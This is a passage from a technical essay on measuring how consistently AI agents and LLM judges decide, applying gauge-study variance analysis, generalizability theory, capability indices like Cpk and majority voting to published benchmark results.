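| Model | Success in a single run | Success in all three runs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% / 68.1% | 45.4% / 57.6% | 12.2 / 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% / 73.1% | 61.2% / 67.3% | 9.0 / 5.8 |
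| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% / 55.5% | 35.7% / 38.2% | 15.1 / 17.3 |

The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions reduce reliability. All three models succeeded in all three runs more often after the instructions were clarified. However, the pair disagreement rate must lie between one and two times the gap in the last column, and that gap narrowed for two models but widened for the third. Much of the improvement seems to come from agents succeeding more often, and there is less evidence that their results became more consistent between runs. The clarified instructions also gave the agents new information about what counts as success, so by the standard for paraphrases they describe a different case.

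Newer agents can be much steadier. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. That is a pair disagreement rate of 1.6%, compared with between 12% and 24% for GPT-5 with the original instructions. The two studies used different software and selections of tasks, so the model may not account for the whole difference.

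Results still vary on harder work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks that usually involved several business programs, and gave partial credit for completed steps. One model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. None of those runs completed the task, so a pass-or-fail measure would count them as identical failures.

### Repeated runs of different configurations

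Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, came closer to the design of a gauge study. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' distances from images, and varied the information in the instructions, the use of reasoning, requests to check the answer, the time limit and the model size. Each of the 432 resulting configurations ran five times on every task.

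On the three tasks that allowed this analysis, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration, and the rest was between configurations. A developer who tried two configurations once each could easily choose the worse one. Repeatability also depended heavily on the task. The consistency score for making a genuine attempt was 0.99 on the DNA sequence classification task and 0.73 on the galaxy image task.

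The 54% applies to this set of configurations, not to agents in general. Most of the configurations differed in ways that ought to affect the result. For example, one version of the instructions contained no extra help and another contained a full recipe. The differences between configurations therefore don't measure reproducibility, and a narrower range of configurations would have made the run-to-run share larger. The calculation also leaves out runs that reached the time limit without an answer. On a task about the structure of RNA, 72% of configurations finished some of their five runs but not all of them, and a user would notice that inconsistency too.

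### Benchmark statistics and gauge-study equivalents

The next table compares the statistics in this section with their nearest equivalents in a factory study.

| Statistic | What it reports | What it hides | Nearest gauge-study counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate (pass@1) | How often the agent succeeds overall | Whether it fails on the same tasks each time | Average agreement with the known standard |
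| Standard deviation of the score between runs | How much the average changes on the same tasks | Gains and losses on single tasks that cancel out | Repeatability of an average over many parts |
| Standard error with both variance terms | Uncertainty about performance on similar tasks | How much comes from tasks and how much from runs | Uncertainty of an average over sampled parts |
| Pass@*k* | Share of tasks solved at least once in *k* runs | How many attempts failed | None, since a factory doesn't keep the best of several readings |
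| Pass^*k* | Share of tasks solved in all *k* runs | Whether the other tasks fail always or sometimes | Share of parts that an inspector rates correctly in every trial |
| Outcome consistency, (2*p* − 1)² | 1 minus twice the pair disagreement rate | Which result repeats, and differences between wrong decisions | An inspector's agreement with their own ratings |
| Accuracy ratio after a paraphrase or fault | Change in average accuracy | Single results that change in opposite directions | Difference between appraisers' averages, without the interaction |
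| Share of variance within configurations | Run-to-run variation relative to the total | The size of the variation, and its dependence on the configurations tested | Repeatability as a share of total variance |
| Reliability of model rankings | Whether models would keep their order with other tasks and scaffolds | Whether any single decision repeats | ICC, with models in the place of parts |

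## Separating the agent's variation from the grader's

When a language model grades an agent's work, a change in the result between runs may come from the agent, the grader or both. Some of the label changes in Larsen's refusal study, for example, came from the grader. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured a grader's variation alone by keeping the answers fixed. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 compared two models' stored answers to 500 questions, then repeated the comparisons. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of the questions. Most changes were on close calls. The outcome changed 43% of the time where a separate run had shown a tie, compared with about 5% where it had shown a clear preference.

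### Grading stored outputs again

To measure the grader's variation, an evaluator stores one output and grades it several times. Running the agent several times on the same case and grading each output once gives the agent's and the grader's variation together. The difference between the two variances is the agent's part:

variance across fresh outputs = variance across regrades of one output + variance between outputs' average grades

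*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses the law of total variance to separate noise in evaluating an agent from real differences between the agents that repeated development runs produce.

Pair disagreement rates can be subtracted in the same way, because each is twice a variance. Suppose a refund agent decides a complaint correctly in 80% of runs, and the grader marks any output correctly 90% of the time. Two fresh outputs then get different grades in 38.5% of pairs, and two gradings of the same output differ in 18%, a difference of 20.5 percentage points.

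The agent's decisions differ in 32% of pairs, not the 20.5% that subtraction gives. Subtraction gives too low a figure because grading errors also make some different decisions look the same. If the grader errs equally often on every output, the evaluator can correct for this by dividing the result of the subtraction by 1 minus twice the regrade disagreement, which gives 20.5% / 0.64 = 32%.

With a large set of cases, two runs per case are enough. The evaluator grades the first output twice and the second once, so each case provides one regrade pair and one rerun pair. Two precautions help:

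- A provider may return a saved answer to an identical grading request, which would make the grader look steadier than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests adding a meaningless unique string to each request.
- Outputs graded in the same session may share errors. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), which concerns presentations for banks, recommends assigning documents to grading sessions at random.

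*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) applied both halves of the design to agents that use tools and images in 258 scenarios. It ran each of two agents three times from start to finish, and separately graded a fixed set of each agent's outputs three times. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Agent | Standard deviation, full reruns | Standard deviation, regrading only | Left for the agent |
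|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points | 0.75 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points | Negative variance |

Kimi's runs may still have varied despite its negative result, because a standard deviation from three scores is so imprecise that the true value could be four times as large. The evaluators could learn much more from the same data by counting how often a rerun or a regrade changed each scenario's result. Even then, the variation attributed to the agent would include variation from the simulated user, which also started afresh in each full run.

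Some graders have several stages that can vary, such as graders of interactive web pages, where one stage plans and performs the clicks and another scores the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) repeated the stages separately. For pages by Claude Opus 4.7, the standard deviation was 10.4 rating points from generating the pages and 8.5 from scoring alone. For Qwen3.7, scoring was the main source of variation, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

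### Generalizability theory

With several graders, wordings and runs, a single subtraction can no longer separate their effects. Psychologists faced the same problem with exams, where a pupil's mark depends on the task and the rater as well as on the pupil. They developed generalizability theory, which generalizes the variance-component analysis in a gauge study.

The theory distinguishes the object of measurement, whose differences the scores are meant to measure, from the facets, which are the sources of error. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), pupils are the object, and tasks and raters are the facets. Crossing all three gives seven variance components: one each for pupils, tasks and raters, three for their pairwise interactions, and a remainder.

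In a gauge study of an agent's decisions, the object being measured is the case. For benchmarks, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the AI system as the object instead.

A generalizability study (G-study) first estimates the variance components from a pilot. A decision study (D-study) then predicts the error of a new design by dividing each component by the number of levels the design averages over. This calculation extends the two-term formula for benchmark scores to any number of facets.

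The refund study can serve as a pilot. Its variances were 400 for complaints, 4 for wordings, 12 for their interaction and 9 for runs. If a retailer wants to estimate the average refund from *n* complaints, *v* wordings and *r* runs of each combination, the squared standard error is:

400/*n* + 4/*v* + 12/*nv* + 9/*nvr*

The next table shows four ways to spend 900 runs.

| Complaints | Wordings | Runs per combination | Standard error of the average |
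|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 3 | $2.32 |
| 900 | 1 | 1 | $2.11 |
| 180 | 5 | 1 | $1.75 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 | $1.64 |

With one wording, the standard error can never fall below $2, however many complaints the retailer adds. Run variance contributes only 9/900 = 0.01 to the squared error in every row, so paying for more runs would barely reduce the standard error of the average. But each customer receives a single refund, and the refund on any one complaint still varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $3.

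A projection's accuracy also depends on its pilot, and three wordings gave a very rough estimate of the wording variance. Projections about repeats can be more dependable. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) used the first ten repeats in three existing data sets to predict how reliable an average over more repeats would be. The predictions met the paper's criterion, an error of at most 0.05, in 37 of 39 checks and partly met it in the other two. Using the same number of repeats for every data set did not work, so the paper recommends calculating the number from a pilot.

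### Judges and prompts in a safety benchmark

Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this method to AI graders, usually called judges. In the safety experiment, three judges rated 141 stored responses from four models as safe or unsafe. The full design used five wordings of the judges' instructions and eight repeats.

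| Source | Share of the variance of the average safety rating |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge-by-response interaction | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-wording interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | Under 0.5% |
| Repeats | Under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible. Adding judges is projected to help more than adding repeats. Compared with one judge and one wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

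Wording alone has a small share because rewording the instructions barely moved the judges' combined average. But it affected some judges differently from others, and the 12.4% measures that difference. The published shares seem to describe the full design, since they reproduce the 49% only on that reading. With one judge and one wording, the judge's variance would be three times as large and the judge-by-wording interaction fifteen times as large, making the interaction the biggest source of error. A company with a single grader and a single set of instructions therefore can't assume that the wording has little effect on its scores.

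The experiment also doesn't show whether the four models would repeat their responses, because the responses were fixed. Messing notes that repeat noise is large for a single response, so the small share for repeats doesn't mean that the judges' verdicts repeat. The noise nearly vanishes from the average because the calculation divides it by the total number of gradings, about 17,000 in the full design.

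An interaction can also affect individual rulings without showing up in an average. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), AI judges ruled on submissions under different methods and in different software. The interaction between method and software explained 0.0% of the variance in average odds, yet the combination clearly affected which submissions received a different ruling.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average, and the wording terms together made up only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not ask for an answer letter, because many of the responses to it ran too long and were cut off. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70%. As in Mehta's experiment, a scoring problem can look like sensitivity to wording.

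Collecting more data does not correct the error from relying on a single judge. In an experiment with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, Messing calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons narrowed them around that one judge's opinion.

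### Strict and lenient judges

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered each item several times, and the same five models judged every answer. The items came from MT-Bench, which has 80 general questions marked from 1 to 10, and MindEval, which has 50 simulated mental-health conversations marked from 1 to 5.

| Model being judged | MT-Bench, variance between runs | MT-Bench, variance between judges | MindEval, variance between runs | MindEval, variance between judges |
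|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 0.947 | 0.100 | 0.523 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.503 | 0.019 | 0.280 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.016 | 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.002 | 0.155 |

Judge variance exceeds run variance for every model on both benchmarks. Judge variance measures lasting differences in strictness between judges, but not the variation when one judge grades the same answer twice. That variation is included in the remainder, which is larger than the judge variance for every model on MT-Bench. The two zeros are negative estimates that were set to zero, so they aren't evidence that Gemini and Claude repeated their answers. Run variance here doesn't count contradictions between answers that earn the same mark.

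Zhu and colleagues report that judges account for more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark score based on one judge and one answer per question. For the mark on a single MT-Bench answer, the judges' share calculated from the same variance components is only 18% to 29%. The share is larger for the benchmark score because averaging over 80 questions reduces the variance from every source except the judge, who marks all of them.

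Their remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each grades an equal share of the answers and their differences in strictness cancel out. This costs no more than using one judge. In simulations with five gradings per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of rankings, and rotation reduced this to 20%. Rotation makes the average fairer but not the individual grades, because one answer still gets a strict judge and the next a lenient one. To test whether an agent repeats its decision on a case, an evaluator should therefore use the same judge for all runs of that case.

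Evaluators can't correct for a judge's strictness on one benchmark and reuse that correction on another. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

Other studies also find more variation between judges than within one judge's repeated grades. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini grade samples ten times and compared it with two other judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within GPT-4o Mini's grades, depending on the measure, and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. The variance between judges was therefore about 5 to 17 times the variance within the judge. The paper describes it as two to four times larger, but that is the ratio of the standard deviations. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*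 (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance within a judge.

Judges that are agents may be less consistent. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that opened files and inspected code before choosing the better of two evaluation programs. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed 84.2% of the time, slightly less than the 86.6% agreement between two different models. Evaluators who use this kind of judge should measure its repeatability before paying for a panel.

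### How wording changes a judge's verdict

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies verdicts instead of marks. It splits the disagreement between two gradings into parts for prompt wording, candidate answer order, the interaction of the two, and repeated calls. These parts add up to the total pair disagreement rate.

One experiment measured how much chance differences between calls can be mistaken for an effect of wording. The judge received identical prompts under different hidden labels, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the usual estimate was 4.1 percentage points, while a corrected estimate that never compares a call with itself was −0.5. The correction can also change which judge looks more sensitive to wording. The usual estimates were 2.5 points for Qwen3.6 and 1.9 for Gemma-3, but the corrected estimates were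 0.5 and 1.8.

Lowering the temperature made judges more repeatable and also more dependent on wording. The next table shows the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Part of the disagreement rate | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 35.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Wording, corrected | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Wording, usual estimate | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |

Suppose a judge passes an output 60% of the time under wording A and 40% under wording B. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely verdict, so it always passes the output under A and always fails it under B. For Qwen, setting the temperature to zero still raised agreement between single gradings under different wordings from 57% to 71%. But detecting the variation that remains means grading with several wordings, because repeating one prompt at temperature zero reveals almost none of it.

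A steadier judge may also be less able to tell answers apart. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning and gave it fewer instructions, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, but the share of questions it called a tie rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

### Errors that all graders share

Subtracting the grader's variance accounts only for grading errors that vary. If a grader always accepts refunds without a receipt, regrading shows no disagreement and the grader's variance is zero. If every judge on a panel does the same, the variance between judges is also zero. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by the whole panel becomes part of the average they use as their reference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, finds that judges are precise but each is wrong in its own direction, so replication "sharpens a biased estimate".

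Adding judges helps less than the number suggests. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provided as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate their shared errors. Repeated votes from one model add even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found a correlation of at least 0.94 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model on one test.

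Sometimes the shared error comes from the grading software. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) had a second judge regrade 207 agent runs, and its scores matched the first judge's in 79% of them. But both judges used the same automatic analysis of the agent's code, so a mistake in that analysis would have misled them both.

Finding shared errors requires an outside reference, such as human labels. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 runs. The main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, failed 12 of the 44 runs that most experts passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that most experts failed. Switching judges raised Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate from 48.8% to as much as 58.5%, a far larger change than any regrading produced, though the agents' ranking stayed nearly the same.

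### When rules or records can replace the grader

Measuring repeatability often requires no grader. If a refund agent records "approved, $60" in a database, a program can check whether the records from two runs match exactly, without needing the correct decision for reference.

A program can check correctness only if the evaluator can state every acceptable result in advance. It can easily check a database to see whether an agent followed the instruction "Refund $60 to the original card and change nothing else", but not "Give reasonable compensation", unless a policy defines the amount. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) advises checking records that should have stayed the same. Otherwise, an agent could pay the right customer, close somebody else's account and still pass.

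Where these conditions hold, fixed rules can be more accurate as well as more repeatable. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two graders with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that inspected the software's final state agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and a language model that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95.

A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a checking program for a banking task and left a permitted query about past disputes off its list of allowed actions. The program rejected all nine valid solutions. Rerunning it would have given the same results, so evaluators need to test such programs on solutions they know to be right, including unusual ones.

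Database records also don't show what the agent tells the customer. An agent might pay the correct refund but promise that it will arrive tomorrow when it takes a week. A model or a person still has to grade the message. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses fixed programs to grade most goals and a language model to grade the two that are subjective.

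## Capability indices for agent decisions

Evaluators with a trustworthy grader can treat an agent as a process and measure how often its decisions stay within limits. Manufacturers usually do this for their own processes with a capability index.

### Cp and Cpk

The two most common indices are Cp and Cpk. With σ for the standard deviation of the output and μ for its average, NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines them as:

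Cp = (upper limit − lower limit) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (upper limit − μ) / 3σ and (μ − lower limit) / 3σ

Cp depends only on the width of the range and the spread. Cpk also falls when the average moves away from the middle of the range.

For the refund agent, the output to examine is the error on each refund, which is the amount paid minus the correct amount. The standard deviation was $5, and the retailer allows errors of up to $15 in either direction. If the agent also pays $3 too much on average, Cp is 30/30 = 1.0 and Cpk is (15 − 3)/15 = 0.8. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.84% of refunds fall outside the limits, about three times as many as if the average error were zero.

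Cp is the reciprocal of the precision-to-tolerance ratio when both use the same spread. The refund agent's ratio was 100%, which matches its Cp of 1.0. With the older multiplier of 5.15, the ratio was 86%, and an evaluator who took its reciprocal, about 1.17, as the Cp would overstate the agent's capability.

Many manufacturers require a Cpk of at least 1.33. The retailer could reach this by cutting the refund agent's standard deviation to $3, or to $3.75 if it also subtracted $3 from every refund to remove the average error. The subtraction alone would raise Cpk from 0.8 to 1.0 without making any decision more repeatable.

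The indices are only as meaningful as the limits used to calculate them. If the retailer widened its tolerance to $20 either way, Cpk would rise to 1.13 even if every refund stayed the same. Cpk also treats all results inside the range alike, so a customer who gets $14 too little counts the same as one who gets the right amount. Cpm, a less common index, adds a penalty when the average is off target. The refund agent's Cpm is 0.86.

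#### Which spread to use

Both indices also assume a stable process. Engineers calculate Cp and Cpk from short-term variation. When they use overall variation, which includes shifts over time, they call the indices Pp and Ppk (Jiang and Yang, 2026, *Practical Process Capability Indices Workflows*).

For the refund agent, runs under one wording have a standard deviation of only $3, which gives a Cpk of 12/9 = 1.33. The $5 figure includes changes of wording, so the 0.8 is strictly a Ppk. A supplier could advertise 1.33 and a customer measure 0.8 for the same agent. The lower figure is safer for a retailer whose staff keep editing the instructions. On a hosted model, neither figure holds after the provider changes the system.

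Even the $5 may be too small, because it comes from comparing the agent's refunds with one another and so leaves out any error the agent repeats under every wording. Such errors can average out to zero, as when an agent always overpays for furniture and underpays for clothes. If they had a standard deviation of $4 across complaints, the total standard deviation would be $6.40 and the index would fall from 0.8 to 0.62. To include them, the evaluator has to calculate the standard deviation from the differences between the refunds and the right amounts.

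### Errors that do not follow a normal distribution

Calculating an ordinary Cpk from data that are not normal is "fundamentally incorrect" but "surprisingly common," according to Jiang and Yang. The result can be misleading, for example, when an agent chooses between a few outcomes.

The earlier agent pays $60 on a complaint in 99 runs out of 100 and $90 in the other. If $60 is right, its Cpk is about 1.64, well above the usual requirement of 1.33, even though one refund in a hundred is $30 too high.

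The usual replacement for non-normal data uses the 0.135th and 99.865th percentiles, which in a normal distribution are three standard deviations either side of the average. Jiang and Yang's version divides the distance from the median to the limit by the distance from the median to the percentile on that side. This gives 15/30 = 0.5 for this agent, a clear failure. NIST divides the same distance by half the distance between the two percentiles, which gives 1.0.

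Such extreme percentiles also take many runs to estimate, because only about one run in 740 lies beyond the upper one. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that the agent never pays $90. The evaluator would then see no variation and could not calculate any of these indices.

Transforming the data, for example by taking logarithms, would not help here, because no smooth transformation turns two separate values into a normal distribution. For an agent like this one, the evaluator should simply report that 1% of refunds were outside the limits.

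### Small samples

A calculated Cpk is an estimate, and factories often base it on 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang explain in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) that a process whose true Cpk exactly equals the required value passes only about half the time. For an estimated Cpk of 0.8 from 50 independent refunds, NIST's approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98.

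NIST says that capability studies generally need at least 100 values, which should be independent. The refund study had 90 runs but only ten complaints and three wordings, so its estimate is much less certain than one from 90 independent runs would be. The range given earlier for its precision-to-tolerance ratio, 92% to 225%, corresponds to a Cp of 0.44 to 1.09.

Jiang and Yang don't conclude that factories should abandon the index. They recommend adding a safety margin:

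estimated Cpk ≥ required Cpk + *k* × standard error

The value of *k* depends on the cost of approving a bad process relative to the cost of rejecting a good one. If the first is nine times the second, the buyer should accept at most a 1 in 10 chance that the true Cpk is too low, which makes *k* about 1.28. To meet a requirement of 1.33, an agent would then need an estimated Cpk of about 1.54 from 50 independent refunds, or 1.43 from 200.

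This handles the problem of small samples well, but it does not correct the error from a badly chosen distribution. That error remains even as the sample grows and the margin shrinks.

### Converting error rates for yes-or-no decisions

A yes-or-no decision has no distance to a limit, so an evaluator cannot calculate Cpk directly but can work backwards to it from the share of defective decisions. The evaluator finds how many standard deviations from the average would leave that share in one tail of a normal distribution, then divides by three.

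In Priest's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money differed between writing styles in 3.8% of pairs. A 3.8% defect rate corresponds to a tolerance limit 1.77 standard deviations from the average. Dividing 1.77 by 3 gives an equivalent capability index of 0.59.

| Defective decisions | Equivalent index |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 3.8% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.78 |
| 0.135% | 1.00 |
| 32 per million | 1.33 |
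| 3.4 per million | 1.50 |

Counting every disagreement as a defect is too harsh, because one of the two conflicting decisions may be right. But if the facts allow only one right decision, at least one of the two must be wrong, so the error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini gets at least 1.9% of decisions wrong, and its index is at most 0.69. The true index could be far lower, because errors that occur in every style produce no disagreement.

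The defect rate is clearer than the index. Reducing defects from 3.8% to 1% means 28 fewer customers in every thousand get a wrong decision, but the index only rises from 0.59 to 0.78. The index also doesn't distinguish wrong refusals from wrong payments, and it is infinite when a test has no defects. Readers have to know how many limits the index assumes, because 1.33 means 32 defects per million with one limit and 64 with two.

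The standards body ASTM likewise treats capability based on counts of defective units separately from Cp and Cpk. Converting to an index is mainly useful for showing a factory engineer how far agents are from industrial practice. An agent that makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases has an index of 0.78, which would fail almost any supplier review.

### An index for two industrial AI systems

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapted Cpk to AI systems and applied it to two that companies already use. Their method has four steps. The evaluator agrees a minimum score with the business, draws a representative sample of cases, estimates a 95% confidence interval for the score, and calculates:

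index = (score − minimum) / (score − lower end of the interval)

They calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new samples at random from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score for each sample. They consider an index below 1.0 unacceptable and one above 2.0 excellent.

| System | Result | Minimum | 95% interval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates free deck space on oil platforms from photographs | 35 of 42 images correct | 70% | 71.4% to 92.9% | 1.12 |
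| Detects credit card fraud | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds caught | 98% | 98.55% to 99.67% | 1.98 |

Albertini and colleagues conclude from the index of 1.12 that the deck system's safety margin is small compared with its "instability". But the interval is wide mainly because the system was tested on only 42 images. If it had been right on 350 of 420 images, the same 83%, its index would be about 3.7, which counts as excellent.

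The reason is that the formula replaces Cpk's standard deviation with the half-width of a confidence interval. The standard deviation of a process stays about the same however many parts an engineer measures, whereas a confidence interval narrows as the sample grows. The next table shows the effect for a system that scores 80% against a minimum of 75%.

| Cases tested | Half-width of the interval | Index |
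|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 points | 0.64 |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 1.28 |
| 1,600 | 2.0 points | 2.55 |

The system gets a fifth of its cases wrong in every row, yet its rating goes from unacceptable to excellent. An index above 1 means the whole interval lies above the minimum, so the index shows whether the average score passes. It doesn't measure the spread of decisions, and it can't detect run-to-run variation because the bootstrap reuses stored results and never runs the system again.

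The fraud result shows the same dependence. A standard calculation for 9,033 frauds gives an interval about a third as wide as the published one, and an index of about 5.6 instead of 1.98. The published interval is about as wide as a sample of 1,100 frauds would give, so the bootstrap may have used only some of the cases.

Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, who all liked the method and said they would adopt it. Two of them had worked on the systems under test, and all four heard a presentation of the results first. They agreed most strongly about the bootstrap and the confidence interval. One of the two independent practitioners doubted that the final index was worth adding when the score was far from the minimum, because the decision would already be obvious. The same person also questioned whether businesses could set a minimum for very abstract problems.

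Albertini and colleagues reply that a standard number leaves less to an engineer's personal judgement, especially when a company monitors a system over time. But during monitoring, the number would change whenever the sample size did. Reporting the interval next to the minimum gives the same evidence and is harder to misread. For instance, the deck system needed 70% and probably achieves at least 71%.

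### Majority voting

If an agent makes too many errors, a company can run it several times on each case and take the majority decision. When every run has the same chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that the majority is wrong.

| Chance that one run is wrong | Wrong majority, 5 votes | Wrong majority, 13 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
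| 20% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 32% | 23% |
| 60% | 68% | 77% |

Majority voting improves accuracy when a single run is usually right and reduces it when a single run is usually wrong. Either way, it makes the decision more repeatable. On a case where each run is wrong 60% of the time, two single runs disagree 48% of the time, while two 13-vote majorities disagree 35% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of votes grows, the result settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

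An agent's average error rate is not enough to determine whether majority voting will help. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5% of runs. If every case has a 5% chance of error on each run, a majority vote over five runs reduces the error rate to 0.12%. If the agent is always wrong on 5% of cases and always right on the rest, voting leaves the error rate at 5%.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured both effects on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples per question. Voting raised the average accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions. A few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points, which outweighed many smaller losses. Both models are weak and the questions were very hard, so voting should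 do less damage on routine decisions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models as graders of whether an agent's work met a requirement. Voting across repeated runs usually helped, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B on coding work, where using nine votes lowered its score by 3.6 points. On about a fifth of the coding checks, its individual votes were usually wrong, and its accuracy on those checks fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. The paper used the same nine runs to select these checks and to measure the drop, which probably exaggerates it.

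Averaging has a similar limit when the decision is an amount of money. The standard deviation cannot fall below $4, no matter how many runs the retailer averages under one wording. Because the average error stays at $3, averaging can raise the index from 0.8 to at most 1.0, which is still below 1.33.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Six Sigma is a quality programme that Motorola began in the 1980s, with a target of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. That rate corresponds to 4.5 standard deviations rather than six, because the programme allows for the process average to drift by 1.5. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, report that voting can bring AI agents to this standard.

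A system from the company Lyzr first splits a task into small actions, such as extracting the line items from an invoice. Five agents carry out each action separately, using inexpensive models from different providers. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks the best answer from that group. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

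Patel and colleagues tested the system on financial documents, customer support and contracts. They report that defects fell from 50,000 per million actions with a single GPT-4o-mini agent to 1,100 with five votes and to 3.4 with up to 13 votes.

These defect rates come from the binomial formula with an error rate of 5% per agent, according to an appendix, not from counting observed errors. The paper does not give the number of actions tested. The formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 votes, so the 3.4 seems to be the Six Sigma target rather than a result.

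The calculation also assumes 13 votes on every action, whereas the system usually stops at five. A 3–2 vote meets the 60% rule, but the paper describes the system adding agents after 3–2 votes and, in one example, after a 4–1 vote. If the system accepted 4–1 votes, about 30 actions per million would end with a wrong answer after the first five votes, even if errors were independent. Adding agents after every split vote would prevent most of these errors, but about 23% of actions would then need more agents, whereas Patel and colleagues report that only about 11% did.

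#### Shared errors

The bigger problem is the assumption that agents make independent errors. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between errors by models from different providers. Under their own formula for correlated errors, this means an 8% chance that all the agents succeed or fail together. With a 5% error rate, shared failures alone cause 0.4% of actions (0.08 × 5%) to go wrong, or 4,000 per million.

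The paper states that 11 votes meet the Six Sigma standard at correlations up to 0.99. But 11 votes produce 5.8 defects per million even with no correlation, which misses the standard. By the formula, 13 votes meet it only if the correlation is no more than about 0.00005.

Other studies have found much more overlap between models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a correlation of 0.39. The majority was right on 72% of items, but would have been right on about 94% if the judges had made independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

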